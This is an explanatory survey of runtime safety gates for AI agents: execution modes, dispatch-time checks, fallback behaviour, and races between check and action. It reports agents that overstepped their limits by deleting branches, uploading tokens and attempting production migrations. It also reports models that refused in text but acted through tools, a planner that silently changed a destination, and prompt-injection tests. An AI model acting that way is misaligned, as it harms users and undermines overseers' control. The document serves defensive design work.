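# Runtime safety gates for autonomous agents: execution modes, utility-based dispatch and fallback on error

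## What a runtime safety gate is and which failures it addresses

A runtime safety gate is a check that decides whether an autonomous agent's proposed action may take effect. An agent is a system that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools or motors, and observes the results. Its planner, which in recent systems is often a large language model, chooses the actions. The gate is separate from the planner and works at dispatch, when the system hands a proposed action to the tool or controller that would carry it out. The gate allows the action, rejects it or redirects it, which can mean asking a person a question. The dispatcher in *VoiceGuard* (2026), which controls a robot arm on a wheelchair, asks for clarification when a spoken command leaves out the target. If a command fails any other check, the dispatcher rejects it and does not move the arm.

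### The agent loop in two cases

An agent with a gate works in a loop. It observes its surroundings, the planner proposes an action, the gate checks the proposal, the system dispatches the action if it passes, and the agent observes the result. Without a gate, every well-formed proposal goes straight to the tool.

A customer asks an airline's booking agent to cancel a reservation. The agent reads the record and proposes a call to the cancellation tool. The airline allows cancellation only under certain conditions of fare, timing and insurance, but the tool may check only that the reservation exists before setting its status to cancelled. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such a tool policy-permissive, meaning that it carries out any well-formed call, even one that the operator's rules forbid. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case in which a gate enforced the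 airline's policy before the tool ran. The reservation was a basic economy fare, more than 24 hours old and uninsured, and the airline had not cancelled any flight on it. The gate checked those fields, blocked the call and returned the reason, leaving the reservation unchanged. The agent then explained the policy to the customer and kept to it when the customer demanded a supervisor override.

The physical case is a rover that can drive to a point. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, simulated a search mission in which a drone locates a victim and a small wheeled robot drives to the position that the drone reports. A language model plans the mission but cannot move anything. Only a conventional program, the orchestrator, can do that, and before each step it checks that:

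- the robot has the skill that the plan names;
- the arguments are valid and match what the user asked for, so that the planner cannot swap an impossible destination for a possible one;
- the step is the next one that the workflow permits;
- the robot's present state meets the preconditions;
- any value that arises only during the mission has arrived and is usable.

The last check matters because the victim's position is not yet available when the planner writes its plan, so planning-time checks cannot validate it. When the experimenters corrupted the drone's coordinate, the orchestrator rejected the drive command and the rover stayed at its starting point.

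Liu and colleagues note that software frameworks typically assume a tool call can be undone or retried, and that this can't be assumed of a robot's actions. The airline case suggests that the assumption is unreliable in software too, because a forbidden cancellation raises no error that would prompt a retry.

### Three failures and the parts that contain them

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes three ways agents fail without continuous human supervision: unverified actions lead to safety violations, unbounded loops make behaviour unstable, and unhandled error states interrupt the work. It proposes a runtime for software agents and robots that combines permission levels, dispatch based on expected utility, and fallback. This division is useful because each failure calls for a different mechanism.

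**Unverified actions.** An action is unverified when nothing outside the planner has compared it with the rules or with the state of the world. Reddy and colleagues tested an agent based on gpt-4o-mini, a small, now old model, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of the failures they observed, 78 percent left the database in a wrong state without any tool error. Larger models can fail this way too. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an ungated agent on the much larger Qwen3-235B made extra changes or changes with wrong arguments in 54 of 100 episodes on the same benchmark, although the policy document contains two warnings that the booking system does not check its own cancellation rules. Such failures also occur outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which the company's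 own coding agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database.

Gates and execution modes are meant to contain this failure. An execution mode is a named permission level that determines which kinds of action the agent may currently take. Ramaswamy and Wang call their five modes "gears". In a mode that permits only observation, the booking agent can read a reservation but cannot cancel it, even if the planner proposes to. In a mode that permits action, the gate can apply two kinds of test. A hard constraint, such as a ban on driving outside the mapped area, blocks an action regardless of its expected benefit. A utility gate allows an action only if its expected benefit, minus expected harm and cost, is greater than the expected value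 of asking or waiting.

**Unbounded loops.** Agents work by repeating steps, so a loop is a fault only when nothing reliable ends it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. It describes code in the open-source project bisheng that called a model again for as long as the model's last reply asked for another tool call, and added each reply to the history it sent back. The code had no call cap or time limit, so only the model could end the loop. The researchers scanned 6,549 repositories and, after manual review, confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects. That is a small share, but their scanner detects only loops that are visible in source code. Agents also create unbounded processes while they run. In the deployment described in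 *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, chat and files responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition.

A gate can even contribute to a loop. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues found that the agent repeatedly ran into the gate without finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five trials. A gate therefore needs limits, such as a maximum number of turns, a time-out, a cap on retries or a budget. Hou and colleagues found that a limit may not stop a loop, because developers sometimes place it outside the path that repeats. One remedy is to check the limit as part of the dispatch decision. Under the rule in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026), an operation goes ahead only if it passes every contract check, has any necessary approval, belongs to an execution that is still active, and falls within the remaining quota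 of tool calls. Anthropic instead limits the number of denials. After 3 consecutive or 20 total denials in a session, Claude Code stops the model and escalates (passes the decision to a person). For robots, the corresponding limit is a stability condition, a mathematical requirement that the system settle instead of drifting or oscillating.

**Unhandled errors** occur when a tool times out, a sensor fails or a gate rejects a proposal, and no one has specified what happens next. The planner then improvises. When Liu and colleagues ran the plan without enforcement and corrupted the drone's coordinate, the language model tried to recover an approximate position from the surrounding text and ordered the rover to go there.

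Fallback is meant to contain this failure. It is behaviour that engineers prepare in advance and that takes over when an error, an alarm or a rejection occurs. It aims to bring the system to a safe state, where it can remain without causing further harm. For a slow rover on level ground, standing still is usually enough, so the orchestrator of Liu and colleagues halts the mission after a failed step and reports it. For the booking agent, a safe state might be an unchanged reservation and a message to a human colleague. Fallback has to work even when the planner itself has failed. In *VoiceGuard*, the stop command goes directly from a local gate to the arm's controller, without a network connection or a model call.

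The gate itself can also fail, and the designer has to choose what happens to actions when it does. A fail-open gate lets them through, and a fail-closed gate blocks them. Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open for their airline gates so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate bookings. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* instead blocks execution whenever a requirement is missing or unresolved. With this approach, an outage of the checking service blocks every action that depends on it, as Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out from their own implementation in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*.

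### Why training, prompts and text filters leave a gap

Training shapes what a model tends to propose, prompt instructions state the rules for the task, and output filters screen the text the model produces. A runtime safety gate instead checks a concrete action and its arguments before the action takes effect, and determines whether it can proceed.

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on training alone, because training optimises a statistical proxy for human preferences over a finite set of situations, whereas a permission rule is explicit and its violations are visible. They assign each of 52 documented incidents to the layer of surrounding software that could have prevented or mitigated it. These assignments are counterfactual judgements, so they make the argument plausible but don't prove it. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work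 for a company that builds such controls and report no evaluation, argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs someone to set the bounds of what it may do. In their view, alignment belongs to the model itself, while authority depends on where and how an organisation deploys it.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. With system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports the same mismatch between text and tool calls across 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, up to 66 percent of the requests that a model had refused in chat got through when it had tools. An output filter would help little here, because the text it examines is a refusal.

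The rover experiment offers the cleanest comparison between instruction and enforcement. Liu and colleagues gave the planner the same prompt in two conditions, spelling out the robots' skills and the workflow rules, but the orchestrator enforced the rules at dispatch in only one of them. The rate of false dispatch, the share of steps that reached the robots despite a fault, was 23 percent without enforcement and zero with it. In a second test bed, with mock interfaces for a humanoid and a four-legged robot, they sent the same plans through both conditions, and enforcement reduced the rate from 9 of 35 steps to none. The zeros call for some caution because the trials covered only 20 scenarios in each test bed, and the injected faults were of kinds that the orchestrator's checks address, so other kinds of fault would have reached the robots.

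The same experiments show why the other measures are still needed. When the planner received a list of the robots' real skills, the share of proposed steps that matched an actual skill rose from 51 to 96 percent. The gate could have refused the invented steps, but it could not have turned them into a working mission. Better training also reduces the harm that gets past the gate. If 2 percent of an agent's proposals are forbidden and the gate lets a tenth of those through, 0.2 percent of all proposals do harm. Training that halves the share of forbidden proposals also halves the harm, provided that the gate's error rate does not rise. The gate is no substitute for this training, since Cartagena and Teixeira found that runtime controls did not detectably deter models from attempting forbidden calls.

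The meaning of "gate" varies somewhat. Reddy and colleagues reserve the word for a fixed rule that reads the proposed call and the current state, and exclude any check that relies on another language model's verdict. Anthropic's check in Claude Code is a language-model classifier. Both are gates in the wider sense because both can allow or block an action before it takes effect. Given the same inputs, a fixed rule always returns the same answer, whereas a classifier's reliability can only be described by an error rate.

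### Two older lines of thought

Control engineers have long put a simple, trustworthy mechanism around a complicated controller. In the usual form, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a monitor watches an unverified primary controller, and a backup controller replaces or modifies its commands when safety requires it. The Simplex architecture is one variety. In May 2016 such a system saved an F-16 student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn. It detected the coming collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with a backup. A second approach comes from decision theory, which treats asking a person as one more option with its own value. A question takes the person's time and attention, so it is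 worth asking when the agent is unsure enough, and a mistake serious enough, that the answer is likely to change what the agent should do.

### Blocking too much and blocking too little

A gate can err by rejecting an acceptable action (a false block) or by allowing a harmful or forbidden one (a miss). Rejecting every action eliminates misses but makes the agent useless, while allowing every action eliminates false blocks but provides no protection.

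Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show the trade-off between false blocks and misses. The first stage of its classifier, a fast filter that leans towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6 percent of a set of real overreaching actions. A slower second stage then reviews whatever the first has flagged. With both stages in place, false blocks fell to 0.4 percent and misses rose to 17 percent. The miss rates are rough because the set held only 52 overreaching actions, but a rise is expected because the second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged.

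Asking a person to approve every action does not avoid the problem. Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts in Anthropic's first account and 97 percent in a later one, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, but people who approve nearly everything stop reading closely and then catch fewer harmful commands than their role in the design suggests.

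Better rules can ease the trade-off between misses and false blocks, so adjusting a threshold is not always the only option. In the airline tests, all 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but 40 of the baggage-change gate's 42 rejections were false blocks. Where both kinds of error remain, the right balance depends on how much harm each would cause. Anthropic accepts a 17 percent miss rate in its classifier for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but advises against using it to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

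## Placing the check where actions take effect

A designer could check an agent's work when the planner writes its plan, when the system dispatches each action, or afterwards in a log. Dispatch is the only point at which the gate can check the complete action, with its final arguments, against the current state of the world and still prevent its effect. A check on the plan alone cannot account for anything that arises during the task, such as the victim's position in the rover mission.

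A check at the tool helps only if no other route leads to the tool. In the robot system of Liu and colleagues, only the orchestrator can move a robot, and it treats the plan as a proposal. Security engineers call this property complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes the monitor before it takes effect. It is harder to achieve for software agents, because an agent with a command line can often reach the same service in several ways. A gate on the cancellation tool achieves little if the agent can also run a script that sends the same request to the booking system. One remedy is to keep credentials away from the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that can add the credential to a web request on the server side after approving the request. A request sent by another route would then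 arrive without the credential.

### What the gate inspects

The orchestrator first checks whether the proposed action exists. Older robot systems could skip this check because their planners chose from a fixed set of actions. A language model writes free text, and a step such as "Carefully organize the workspace" may not match anything a robot can do. Each robot therefore has a library of skills that specifies each skill's argument types and the conditions under which it may run. If the step is not in the library, the orchestrator stops processing it.

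It then checks the arguments. Some tests check only validity. For example, the rover's coordinates must lie between −6 and 10 metres on each axis. Liu and colleagues use the term "request containment" for the rule against replacing the user's destination with another, which also covers any object the user names.

The orchestrator next checks order and state. A workflow contract lists which robots take part in a task and which steps must precede which. In a transport task, for example, a four-legged robot may not leave until a humanoid has loaded it. The orchestrator approves each step once, and the approval cannot be reused, so the system cannot silently repeat a failed step. The orchestrator also confirms that the robot is available and that its current state meets the skill's conditions.

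The remaining check covers values that the mission produces. The plan sends the rover to "victim", a placeholder, and the orchestrator looks up the coordinate when it dispatches the step. If the drone has not published a finite coordinate, the orchestrator rejects the step. The planner may still guess a position from the surrounding text, but the orchestrator uses only the published coordinate.

The orchestrator also checks the whole plan before any robot moves, and allows the planner one revision. This early check saves time but can't replace the later one, since a robot may become unavailable partway through the plan. The planner's instructions and the orchestrator's tests both come from the same written specification, which keeps the rules given to the model consistent with those the system enforces.

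### Separating what the planner knows from what the system enforces

Liu and colleagues compared rules in the prompt with rules enforced at dispatch as part of a larger experiment. Its four conditions varied the planner's information and the enforcement separately, and all used gpt-5.4-mini as the planner. Each of the two test beds had 20 scenarios, of which 12 were normal missions and 8 contained an injected fault. The table gives the rate of false dispatch, meaning faulty steps that reached the robots.

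| Condition | What the planner receives | Enforcement at dispatch | False dispatch, drone and rover | False dispatch, humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | No list of skills | No | 53% | 94% |
| Skill list | The robots' skills and permitted locations | No | 23% | 29% |
| Rules in the prompt | Skills and workflow rules | No | 23% | 26% |
| Full system | The same prompt | Yes | 0% | 0% |

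The list of skills made a large difference, because without it the planner invented many of its steps. Adding the workflow rules to the prompt then changed almost nothing. Only enforcement brought false dispatch to zero, and in the simulation it blocked none of the 12 normal missions.

The simulation included eight fault scenarios. In four, a robot was unavailable. In two, the user asked for a destination outside the permitted area, and in the other two, the drone either sent a corrupted coordinate or found no victim. With the rules only in the prompt, the system dispatched the faulty step in all eight scenarios, and six of those steps made a robot move. The other two caused no movement only because the navigation software happened to reject a malformed goal. In one of the six, the rover kept driving towards an invalid destination until the mission's five-minute limit.

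The full system differed from the prompt-only condition in more than enforcement. It also allowed the planner a revision, and a language model can write a different plan each time it runs. Sending identical plans through both conditions in the second test bed removed these differences, so the gate caused the fall there from 25.7 percent (9 of 35 steps) to zero.

More information also changed how the planner failed. It was asked to carry a red cube to the "rooftop helipad", which was not a known location. Without a skill list, the planner invented a skill. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. With the full set of rules, it silently sent the robot to a known location called "dropoff" instead. Checking that the destination exists would have caught the second plan but not the third, in which every name was valid. Request containment caught the third plan because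 the user had not asked for "dropoff". Liu and colleagues leave open how often other models make such substitutions.

The study supports its main claim, but the zeros are less precise than they look. With eight faults per test bed, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 68 percent, according to the paper's confidence interval. The evidence on false blocks is even weaker, because a gate that wrongly stopped one normal mission in five would still make no errors in 12 missions about 7 percent of the time. Six of the eight faults the researchers chose for the simulation became apparent only at dispatch, so the 23 percent does not measure how often a well-informed planner breaks a rule it could have followed. The researchers ran only two trials on real hardware, both deliveries of a red cube, and draw no statistical conclusion from them. The gate also does not cover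 what happens inside an approved skill, such as a failed grasp.

Request containment depends on a reliable record of what the user asked for. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) makes that record explicit. In the paper's example, a hospital robot must deliver a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, it sees a notice that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. Driving there would be physically safe, so a gate that checks only for collisions and excessive speed would allow it, even though nobody with authority had changed the destination.

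AuthGuard-R requires each action to pass two gates. One checks whether the action is physically safe, and the other checks it against a mission that the operator has confirmed and digitally signed. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits and an expiry time. The system labels each piece of information with its source. Text from a camera may describe the surroundings but cannot change the signed destination. The operator can change the destination by signing a new version of the mission.

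In 240 attack trials with two small planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planner followed the false instruction 109 times, and the authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is unsurprising, since a program was comparing the proposed action with fixed fields. The trials did not include a robot or a full simulator. Turning an ordinary request into the signed mission, which happens earlier, is the harder problem, because the gate will enforce the operator's choice even if they confirm the wrong room.

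### Writing a rule

The checks so far are parts of purpose-built systems. An operator who wants to restrict an existing agent needs a shorter way to state a rule, and *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for this. Each rule has a trigger, the event that activates it; a check, a list of conditions that must all hold; and an enforcement, the action the system takes when they do.

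Their example is an agent with access to a bank account, whose user asks it to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so the transfer should normally go through. The agent might, however, choose a new colleague with the same name. The rule reads:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer, the system evaluates `is_to_family_member` before the transfer happens. If the recipient is the son, the condition fails and the rule has no effect. If the recipient is anyone else, the system pauses and asks the user. If the user declines, the system abandons the transfer.

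The system can also stop the action, carry out a predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the situation, though the last option makes the outcome depend on a model's judgement again. A change in the environment or the end of the task can also trigger a rule. The conditions vary by field, so a rule for a coding agent might check whether a command is destructive, while a rule for a car might check whether an obstacle is within a certain distance. Wang and colleagues report that evaluating such rules takes milliseconds.

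The rule is short because the predicate, `is_to_family_member`, contains most of the logic. The predicate has to identify an account, not just a name. If it compares first names, it will allow the very transfer that the rule is meant to stop. The rule also doesn't limit the amount. An operator can add a limit, but for many tasks the right limit doesn't exist yet when the operator writes the rule.

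### Rules about whole sequences

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use this request to show where rules about single calls are not enough. An allowlist that permits only reading transactions and sending money would block irrelevant tools, but the agent could still send any sum to anyone. Fixed limits on the arguments would not help either. The correct recipient and amount are in a transaction history that the agent has not yet read, so the rule has to refer to the result of an earlier call.

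Sapien expresses such policies as regular expressions, patterns that combine sequence, choice and repetition, and applies them to tool calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying, and it stores the result. It then permits payment only to Acme and only for an amount that appears in the stored result.

The engine enforces the policy by turning the pattern into an automaton, a set of states that mark how far the task has progressed. A call may proceed only if it leads from the current state to another one. Sometimes a call fits the pattern in two places. If an agent has two email tasks, for example, an inbox search could belong to either. The engine then keeps both interpretations, each with its own stored values, and drops one when a later call rules it out. It refuses a call only when no remaining interpretation permits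 it.

A language model writes a new policy for each task. It receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so malicious text on a web page cannot influence the policy. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed on a particular page, however, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched that page. For properties that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can call a model for a yes-or-no answer. If an attacker causes that model to give the wrong answer, the policy's other restrictions still apply.

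Tiffany and colleagues evaluated the policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent and checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks, compared with 83 to 87 percent for allowlists. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, they ruled out 65 percent, compared with 32 percent for allowlists. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools that the task needed, where allowlists are weakest.

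The agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with Sapien than without it. Some tasks failed because of wrong guesses about data the policy writer could not see. For example, one rule required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

A fixed order of calls is less useful when what matters is where information came from. Sending an email to an outside address may be harmless if the text draws only on a public document. The identical call is dangerous if the agent has read both a secret file and an untrusted document that might contain an attacker's instructions. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases:

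```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The system denies action *a* if all three conditions on the right hold. Under two further rules, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or if it depends on a tainted event, so the label passes along any chain of dependence. The rules for secrets work the same way.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this kind of policy on GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, with a document that instructed it to send top-secret plans to an attacker. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a warning in the prompt, and in none with FORGE. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but it also reduced task completion in runs without an attack from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. Part of this loss probably occurs because FORGE treats every message from the model as dependent on the entire conversation so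 far, so one untrusted document taints all later actions, even those that did not use it.

Some violations consist of a missing step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes dashcam video to mark moving objects for a self-driving car. The agent first estimates the camera's own motion, then uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it in any later step. In a recorded run, the agent skipped this validation. Every call was valid and the final output passed its format check, but the result depended on an unverified estimate.

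VIGIL expresses the requirement as a precedence rule with a variable: before a step consumes *x*, an earlier step must have validated the same *x*. Without the shared variable, validating some other file would satisfy the rule. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the rule with the record of the run and identifies the call at fault. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8 percent of violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct.

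A gate cannot enforce every rule about sequences of actions. It can block an action whose precondition is missing, because the record up to that point shows whether the precondition was met. If a rule requires a later action, such as deleting a temporary copy of private data, the gate has no single call to refuse, so VIGIL checks compliance when the run ends.

The record may also be too coarse. If an agent runs a script that reads a file, changes it and sends it elsewhere, VIGIL may detect only one call, and Li and colleagues say that it cannot observe such hidden behaviour. Tiffany and colleagues faced the same problem in Toolathlon, so they barred all agents from using a tool that could run arbitrary Python code and required Sapien's policies to restrict which terminal commands the agent could use.

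### When the state changes after the check

A correct verdict can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap in factory control. In the paper's example, a planner decides to restart a conveyor belt. The language model takes about a second to respond, and an operator may then have to confirm the proposal. Meanwhile, another operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed, but it would now start the belt while someone is working on it.

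Checking again just before dispatch helps, but some delay remains between the check and the action. The gate usually reads a copy of the line's state from a database, while the machine's controller holds the original. A pause may not have reached the copy when the gate reads it, or the operator may press the pause button just after the gate approves the command. A faster gate shortens the delay but does not eliminate it.

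Because the line's state can change after the gate checks it, the last check has to run in the controller, in the same processing cycle that starts the belt. The controller can test whether the line is running, which engineers call an interlock. Alternatively, the command can carry a version number that the gate read from the controller. The controller increases its number whenever the line's state changes, and executes the command only if the two numbers match. The two methods differ when an operator pauses the line and restarts it before the command arrives. The interlock allows the command because the line is running, whereas the version check blocks it because the number has changed.

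| Last check | Change before the check | Change after the check, before the effect | Change made and undone before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate reads a stored copy | Blocks | Misses | Misses |
| Gate compares a version of the copy | Blocks | Misses | Blocks |
| Controller interlock | Blocks | Blocks | Misses |
| Controller compares its own version | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

The first column assumes that the change has reached the copy. D'Agati and colleagues tested what happens when it has not by writing a pause to an emulated controller shortly after submitting each command. When only the gate made the check, the controller acted on a paused line in 567 of 1,100 trials. With either the interlock or the version check in the controller, it did so in none. When the line paused and then resumed, the interlock let through 285 of 1,000 commands and the version check let through none.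 The researchers acknowledge that the zeros follow from the design. The length of the unprotected interval is more informative, and it ranged from a few milliseconds to more than 100 depending on the network. All the controllers were software, so the tests do not establish how a physical plant would behave.

Version numbers can cause false blocks if they cover too much. With one number for all the data in the factory cell, the gate rejected 12 percent of valid commands when an unrelated value changed 20 times a second, and 64 percent at 100 changes a second. For regular updates, the probability of a false block is approximately

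*p* = min(1, λΔ),

where λ is the number of relevant updates per second and Δ is the time in seconds between the gate's two readings. A Δ of about 6.4 milliseconds would account for both figures. The remedy is to reduce λ by counting fewer changes. A number that covered only the variables the command depended on caused no false blocks in that test. In another test, however, the command required a pressure to stay below a limit, and harmless fluctuations led the gate to reject 37 percent of valid commands. A version that advanced only when the condition became true or false removed those errors, at the cost of more work for the database.

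These trials deliberately placed changes inside the vulnerable interval, so they do not show how often such errors occur in a working factory. D'Agati and colleagues estimated that from one workshop's production log. When a decision waited a minute, the state had usually changed in fewer than 1 percent of cases, but this rose to 14 percent for decisions made just as a machine became idle. When a decision waited an hour, the state had changed in 5 to 43 percent of cases. An action that waits for a person's approval is therefore far more exposed to such changes than one that passes straight through a gate, so the gate should check again after the approval.

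The booking agent has the same problem if a colleague changes a reservation between the gate's check and the cancellation. Many databases and web services offer an equivalent of the version check, in which an update succeeds only if the record hasn't changed since the caller read it. The gate can send the version it checked along with the cancellation.

### When the gate itself fails

Sometimes a gate returns no verdict because the checking program crashes or the state database is unavailable. The fail-open airline gates described earlier can then let forbidden cancellations through for as long as the fault lasts. A fail-closed gate prevents this, but it can also block the action that would make the situation safe.

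D'Agati and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating stop commands differently from commands that increase activity, such as restarting a conveyor. Their gate fails closed for commands that increase activity, but a stop command needs only the correct format and passes even when the database is unreachable. The operator decides in advance which commands count as stops, so a planner can't get a restart treated as a stop by relabelling it.

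Even when the gate lets a stop through, a restart sent earlier can still arrive afterwards. The system therefore records the time of each stop and rejects any command for the same machine that the planner decided on before that time. The gate released the restart after the stop in 238 of 330 trials without this rule and in none with it. The rule does not block a restart that has already passed its last check.

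Chepuri and Srivastava also choose fail-closed authorisation, rejecting any action with an invalid signature or an expired mission. Their list of attacks includes one that exploits this choice, in which an attacker who cannot redirect a robot may still keep it standing still with repeated false warnings. The design's trusted components include an emergency controller separate from the planner.

A fail-closed robot needs a set of emergency actions that its operator has authorised in advance, so that it can still halt or hold its position when the normal gate is unavailable. The set has to be small, because anyone who can disable the gate or fake an emergency can trigger any action in it. For a slow rover, it should include stopping but probably not opening a locked door.

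Missing information can let an unsafe action through even when the gate's software works. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If FORGE fails to record that a document was untrusted, the rule against tainted emails does not apply, and a tainted email may go out. By contrast, a rule that requires an approval blocks the action if the record of that approval is lost. Where no rule permits or denies an action, FORGE applies the operator's default. For actions that are hard to undo, requiring proof of permission is safer than relying on detecting a reason to refuse.

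## Choosing execution modes and the rules for moving between them

An execution mode sets the default for whole classes of action. By changing modes, an operator can start a new agent with little authority, expand it as the agent's record grows, and withdraw it after a failure, without rewriting individual rules.

### Sorting actions into modes

A designer starts by listing every action the agent's tools can perform, including those nobody expects it to take. How much permission an action needs depends on whether staff can undo it, how many people or records one call can affect, and how much harm an error does before someone corrects it. The designer then assigns each action to the least restrictive mode with adequate safeguards.

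The airline's booking agent might have four modes. In Read, it looks up records and answers questions. In Propose, it also prepares changes, but a member of staff must approve each one. In Routine, it makes small changes on its own but still needs approval for cancellations. In Extended, it cancels reservations without approval. The gate applies the airline's hard constraints in every mode.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Cost of an error | Lowest mode that permits it without approval |
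|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a reservation | Nothing to undo, unless the agent discloses it | One customer | Usually low | Read |
| Change a seat | Yes, while the old seat is free | One passenger | Low | Routine |
| Add a checked bag | Yes, with a refund | One booking | A small sum | Routine |
| Cancel a reservation | Only if seats remain at that fare | One booking | A lost trip | Extended |
| Rebook everyone on a flight | Rarely | Hundreds of people | High | None |

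The gate has to classify each call, not just the tool, because the same tool may look up one reservation or export all of them, depending on the arguments. Tools' own labels help somewhat. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex always requires approval for a call to a connected app if the tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. This rule handles contradictory labels cautiously, but it doesn't cover a destructive tool that has no label.

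Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, automate the sorting for a platform that manages chain businesses with many brands and locations. Their system gives each task a risk score:

*R* = 0.35*o* + 0.25*n* + 0.25*d* + 0.15*h*

Here *o* is the severity of the operation, which is 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single write, 0.7 for a batch of writes and 1 for the most severe kind. The variable *n* is the number of affected objects, scaled to between 0 and 1. The variable *d* is 1 if the task crosses a boundary between brands or locations and 0 otherwise, and *h* is the recent failure rate of similar tasks. The score selects one of three levels of review. Light review relies on the gate alone. Standard review adds a second model that criticises the plan before execution, and Full review also checks the result afterwards and attempts repairs.

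In a weighted sum, a low value on one property can offset a high value on another. A task with the most severe type of operation scores only about 0.35 if it touches few objects within one brand and similar tasks have not failed. That is well below the 0.60 threshold for Full review, even though the operation may be irreversible. Choosing the mode by the worst property avoids this problem.

The selection rule, as printed, also contains a mistake. Pan and Hou intend Full review for batch changes and tasks that cross boundaries, but their formula assigns a task to Standard review if its score is at most 0.60 *or* it writes anything. A batch write that affects many objects across brands might score 0.70 and still go to Standard review because it writes. Only a task that writes nothing could reach Full review. A designer can catch an error like this by running a few known cases through the rule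 and comparing the results with the intended modes.

Pan and Hou report that 55 percent of tasks on their platform took the Light path and 15 percent received Full review. They report that this cut model costs by 58 percent and delay by 47 percent compared with giving every task Full review, with no loss of safety. The savings are plausible because more than half of the tasks were simple queries. The safety result comes from the developers' own deployment, and nobody has reproduced it independently.

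### Gears and governance states

Ramaswamy and Wang's design has two layers. The lower layer controls individual actions through five modes, or gears, labelled obs, sug, plan, exec and int. The first four seem to stand for observe, suggest, plan and execute, while int could stand for several words, such as intervene or interrupt. The upper layer, for systems of several agents, uses the four governance states of SMARt, an existing lifecycle for managed autonomy: Stable, Meta-cognitive, Assisted and Regulated. Evidence collected while the system runs determines the governance state, which controls how much autonomy the system has. The paper also provides proofs and simulation results for the combined design.

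Separating the two layers is useful because they change at different speeds and under different people's authority. A booking agent may switch between reading and writing many times in one conversation. Its operator decides whether it should be able to write at all, and may revisit that decision only every few weeks. If a single setting controlled both, every switch back to writing would look like a promotion, and staff would soon stop examining promotions.

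One simple way to connect two such layers is to have the upper one limit how much the lower one can allow. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a limit in the company's own use of its coding agent. An administrator's file permits a read-only mode and a mode in which the agent can also edit files in its workspace, but it does not permit unrestricted access.

### Modes in current coding agents

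Claude Code has six modes. The table follows Anthropic's *Permission modes* and leaves out a number of exceptions.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading and exploration | The agent writes a plan and edits no source files until the user approves it |
| Manual | Reading and read-only commands | The system asks the user |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working folder | The system asks the user |
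| Auto | Routine actions, and others that a classifier allows | The system blocks them and tells the agent why |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | The system denies them |
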